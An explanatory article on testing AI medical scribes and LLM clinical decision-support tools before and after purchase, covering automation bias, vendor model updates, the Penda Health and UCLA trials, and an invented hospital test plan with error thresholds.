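Professionals who check a draft remove many of its errors, and vendors and officials often give this check as a reason the errors matter less. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But an LLM's errors may be harder to catch, because speech recognition often produces nonsense words that stand out, whereas an LLM can put the wrong drug into a normal sentence.

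Reviewers also do much worse when they trust the source. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
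|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This experiment shows that expertise alone is a weak defence, but it used images and an invented product, so it cannot show how many errors doctors would miss in a scribe's notes. *For the record* warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

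Careful review also takes time. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which could use up much of the time a scribe saves.

A hospital therefore has to measure how often its own doctors correct the scribe's errors. If 30% of the scribe's drafts contain an error and doctors correct 88% of those drafts, about 4% of signed notes will still have one. If they correct only half, 15% will. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes a suitable method from a Melbourne hospital, where researchers kept the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note of each consultation. Comparing the transcript with the draft shows the scribe's errors, and the final note shows which ones the doctor left uncorrected.

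### When the product changes

A vendor can change its scribe without the hospital noticing. Fox and colleagues tested three products and got no version number for any of them, so they could record only the dates when they made the notes.

The vendor may even switch to another company's LLM, which may handle gaps in a recording differently. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, nobody could make out the patient's name, and a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A new model might leave such a name blank, or invent details where the old one had left a gap.

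The hospital can catch such changes by keeping its test recordings, hiding them from the vendor and running them again at every update. Suppose ten recordings that used to give a clean note give a critical error after an update, and two improve. If the update had made no difference, at least ten of the twelve changes would be for the worse only about 2% of the time. Running the old version twice beforehand shows how much the results vary without an update.

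The contract has to give the hospital time to test updates. It should require perhaps 30 days' notice of a new version or a new underlying model. It can also pin the current version, which means the vendor keeps running it unchanged until the hospital has tested its replacement. Pinning delays improvements, so the contract should let the vendor install urgent security fixes immediately and have the hospital test them afterwards.

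A hospital can keep up with new versions of a tool if it can repeat its test in a week or two. Some vendors and doctors object that any test is out of date by the time it is finished, but that is mainly a problem for slow studies, which may take two years to appear. The hospital can reuse the recordings, fact lists and scoring rules, so a second round costs much less than the first. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to check all 565 notes. If a vendor says that its new version has fixed a problem, the hospital can run the recordings again to check.

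### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested its LLM tool, AI Consult, several times during development. The tool reads the record as a clinician writes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must open a red warning before continuing.

In 2024, Penda's staff reviewed an early version on 100 random cases, 99 of them usable, and rated none of its advice unsafe. By the rule of three, that suggests the rate of unsafe advice was below about 3%. Later, in a randomised trial, an expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 outputs as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, a random sample of 99 cases would contain no unsafe advice only about 1% of the time, so chance probably does not explain the difference. But the two reviews measured different things, because the panel looked only at red warnings from a newer version,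 whereas Penda's own staff scored random cases.

Trying the tool with clinicians revealed faults that an exam would have missed. Advice that appeared only after the patient had left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan. The tool also gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories, so Penda had to loosen the threshold.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a language-model tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Ratings by an LLM showed a larger benefit, with 22% fewer treatment errors. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

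To test whether patients did better with the tool, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Diagnoses, notes and treatment plans were better with the tool. It cost about 4 cents per patient.

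The trial also found that clinicians often rejected good advice. The panel considered 92% of the red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. In 72% of cases, the panel judged the clinician's response unjustified. Human review can therefore reduce a tool's benefits as well as its harms.

A trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. A single hospital cannot run a trial that large, so it will usually have to rely on measures such as errors, time and workload.

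### Trials of AI scribes

AI scribes have saved less time in live trials than in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study, a scribe cut documentation time by 69%. The trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two scribes or to neither. Physicians given Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance.

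Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that roughly 15% of those who had a scribe never used it. Users of both products reported a lower workload but also "occasional" clinically important inaccuracies. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, UCLA wanted to compare the products before introducing one throughout its health system. The trial took two months, so a careful test need not delay a purchase for long.

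Researchers in Wisconsin tested an ambient AI scribe with a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the tool, but at a randomly assigned time. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent about 22 minutes less on documentation each day and were less exhausted, but their professional fulfilment did not clearly improve. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* notes that the researchers published their protocols separately so other hospitals can reuse them.

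Reducing burnout may be a better reason to buy an AI scribe than saving time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of users with burnout fell from 52% to 39% in 30 days, although the study had no control group. A researcher at Mass General Brigham, whose team measured modest time savings at five institutions, thinks those savings are unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout. A hospital testing a scribe should therefore measure both burnout and time saved.

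### A test plan for a mid-sized hospital

In this invented example, a hospital with 150 outpatient doctors, who each see about 40 patients a week, has shortlisted two AI scribes. It decides in advance to accept critical errors in up to 20% of drafts and up to 3% of signed notes. Another hospital could reasonably choose other limits.

The test on recordings takes four weeks. With the patients' consent, the hospital records 60 consultations, including telephone calls and patients with strong accents, while the doctors write their notes as usual. Staff play the recordings to both scribes and keep each scribe's first draft of each note. Two clinicians then score all 180 notes, including the doctors' own, without knowing who wrote them. At ten minutes a note, the scoring takes them 60 hours in total.

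The hospital rejects a scribe that makes critical errors in 18 or more of its 60 drafts. This rule would reject a scribe with a true critical-error rate of 40% about 96% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a rate of 20% about 4% of the time.

In an eight-week pilot, the hospital draws lots to choose 75 doctors to start using the better scribe while the other 75 wait. If they use it in 30% of visits, as doctors did at UCLA, they will produce about 7,200 notes with it. The hospital uses software logs to compare the two groups' time on notes and a survey to compare their exhaustion. UCLA's groups were about the same size, and its estimates had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the hospital would probably notice a time saving of 15% but could easily miss one of 5%.

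The scorers also check a random sample of 300 signed notes against the recordings and drafts. Two scorers each spend 15 minutes on every note, for a total of 150 hours of work.

| When | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 signed notes | 8 or more with a critical error | Pause the pilot |
| After 300 signed notes | 3 or fewer | Accuracy is good enough to expand |
| | 4 to 14 | Stay at 75 doctors, fix the causes and score 300 new notes |
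| | 15 or more | End the pilot |
| After eight weeks | Neither time nor exhaustion has improved | Do not buy |
| At each update | 10 or more of the 60 recordings worse, 2 or fewer better | Keep the old version |
| At any time | A note with a scribe's error has seriously harmed a patient | Pause and investigate |

With three errors in 300 notes, the highest plausible error rate is 2.6%, below the 3% limit. With 15, even the lowest plausible rate is slightly above the limit. The rule is strict. Doctors and a scribe that together had a true error rate of 1% would pass on the first 300 notes only about 65% of the time, but a second chance would raise that to about 88%. The hospital therefore scores another 300 notes if it finds between 3 and 15 errors in the first set. If the second set is also inconclusive, it ends the pilot.

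After the launch, the scorers check 50 signed notes every three months. That is too few to confirm the 3% limit, but enough to reveal a sharp rise in errors.

The two main rounds of scoring take 210 hours. If the scribe saved each of the 150 doctors ten minutes a day, or 25 hours a day in total, it would make up that time in less than nine working days.
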